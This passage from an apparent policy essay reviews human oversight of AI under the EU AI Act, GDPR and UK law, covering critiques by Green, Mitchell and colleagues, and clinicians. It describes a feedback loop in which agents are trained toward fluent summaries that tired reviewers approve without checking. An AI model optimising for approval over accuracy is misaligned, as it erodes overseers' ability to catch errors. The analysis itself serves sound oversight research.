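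Article 26(2) requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, advises hospitals to name qualified staff for each system and give them the technical means to deactivate it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This check could have helped in Detroit, though two officers comparing the same pair of photographs may make the same mistake.

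None of these oversight duties binds anyone yet. Şeker (2026), in *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi*, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, but not ordinary programming, so most permission prompts for coding agents will not be covered. Other parts of the Act are already in force, including transparency duties for chatbots and enforcement of the rules for developers of general-purpose models (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

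The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't otherwise define the phrase, though ministers can do so by regulation. It also permits more solely automated decisions than before, keeping the tightest limits for sensitive data such as health records. People affected can still demand an explanation, put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

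| Rule | Procedure it requires | What it requires of the reviewer's evidence | Applies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person takes part in the decision | Nothing in the text; guidance expects the reviewer to weigh all relevant information | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider builds in ways to oversee and stop the system | Overseers can interpret the output and detect anomalies | No |
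| AI Act, Article 26(2) | The user organisation assigns competent, trained people with authority | Nothing directly | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Human involvement is meaningful | Left open, apart from the extent of profiling | Yes |

None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how many unsound items its reviewers approve. The guidance on Article 22 comes closest to addressing evidence, but "all relevant information" helps only if someone has recorded the fact that matters. The invoice transfer would fall outside Article 22 anyway, since it isn't a decision about a person.

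### Proving that oversight works

Green thinks such rules do too little good and also cause harm. Because people are generally poor at correcting algorithms, requiring a person to oversee one creates a false sense of security and makes flawed systems look acceptable. The requirement also lets agencies promote an algorithm as better than human judgement, then blame the human when it fails. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but told critics it was only a second opinion.

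Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the score's errors, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence cannot improve sentencing.

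Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to justify in writing that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that this one is trustworthy. Where a decision needs a lot of individual discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show by experiment that they can, first with laypeople and then with the officials who will do the job. It would have to publish its justification and evidence, win approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the algorithm after adoption. Green models the approval step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

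Critics could object that this standard would keep out useful systems. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than the AI alone. Such a system would improve decisions and still fail Green's separate requirement that people be able to oversee it. Green could reply that the agency should then stop claiming that oversight makes the system safe. The objection is stronger where the alternative is an overworked official with no help, because that official has never had to meet a similar standard.

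Mitchell and colleagues start from the reviewer's working conditions. They expect long use of agents to cause a loss of skill, and they also describe a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve fluent summaries, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and further training makes the next summaries even easier to approve without careful checking.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers would limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions into coherent batches, and require explicit verification before consequential steps. Organisations would schedule breaks, rotate staff, reward scrutiny over output, and assign reviews to people who don't benefit from the approval. In the invoice case, the user wanted the reconciliation finished and was also its only reviewer. Organisations could also track whether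 reviewers request more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change their behaviour just to score well on it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and needs someone to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't prove that people won't adapt. Several of the mechanisms Mitchell and colleagues propose come from research on other kinds of automation, and they report no trial of the whole set with people who supervise agents, so Green's demand for evidence should apply to these designs too. If they are right that skills decline, reviewers who pass an agency's experiment may fail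 it within a year, so the agency would have to repeat it.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen (2026) set out four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients. As summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician needs knowledge of the AI system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build in these conditions from procurement to decommissioning rather than rely on individual vigilance.

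Others doubt that clinicians can work under such conditions. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that their working constraints prevent them from really questioning an algorithm's output, so their oversight is more symbolic than protective. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Nicholson Price wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians for oversight.

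The four conditions concern the clinician and the system more than the evidence about a particular patient. A radiologist may know how a model works, have ten minutes to review the case and be free to overrule the model, but still miss a finding that appears only in an older scan nobody attached. The conditions help, because a radiologist who knows that the model receives only one earlier study might ask for the scan, but they don't guarantee that the decisive evidence is available.

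The document that goes out is not always the version a person approved. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, proposes tying each approval to a specific version of a document.
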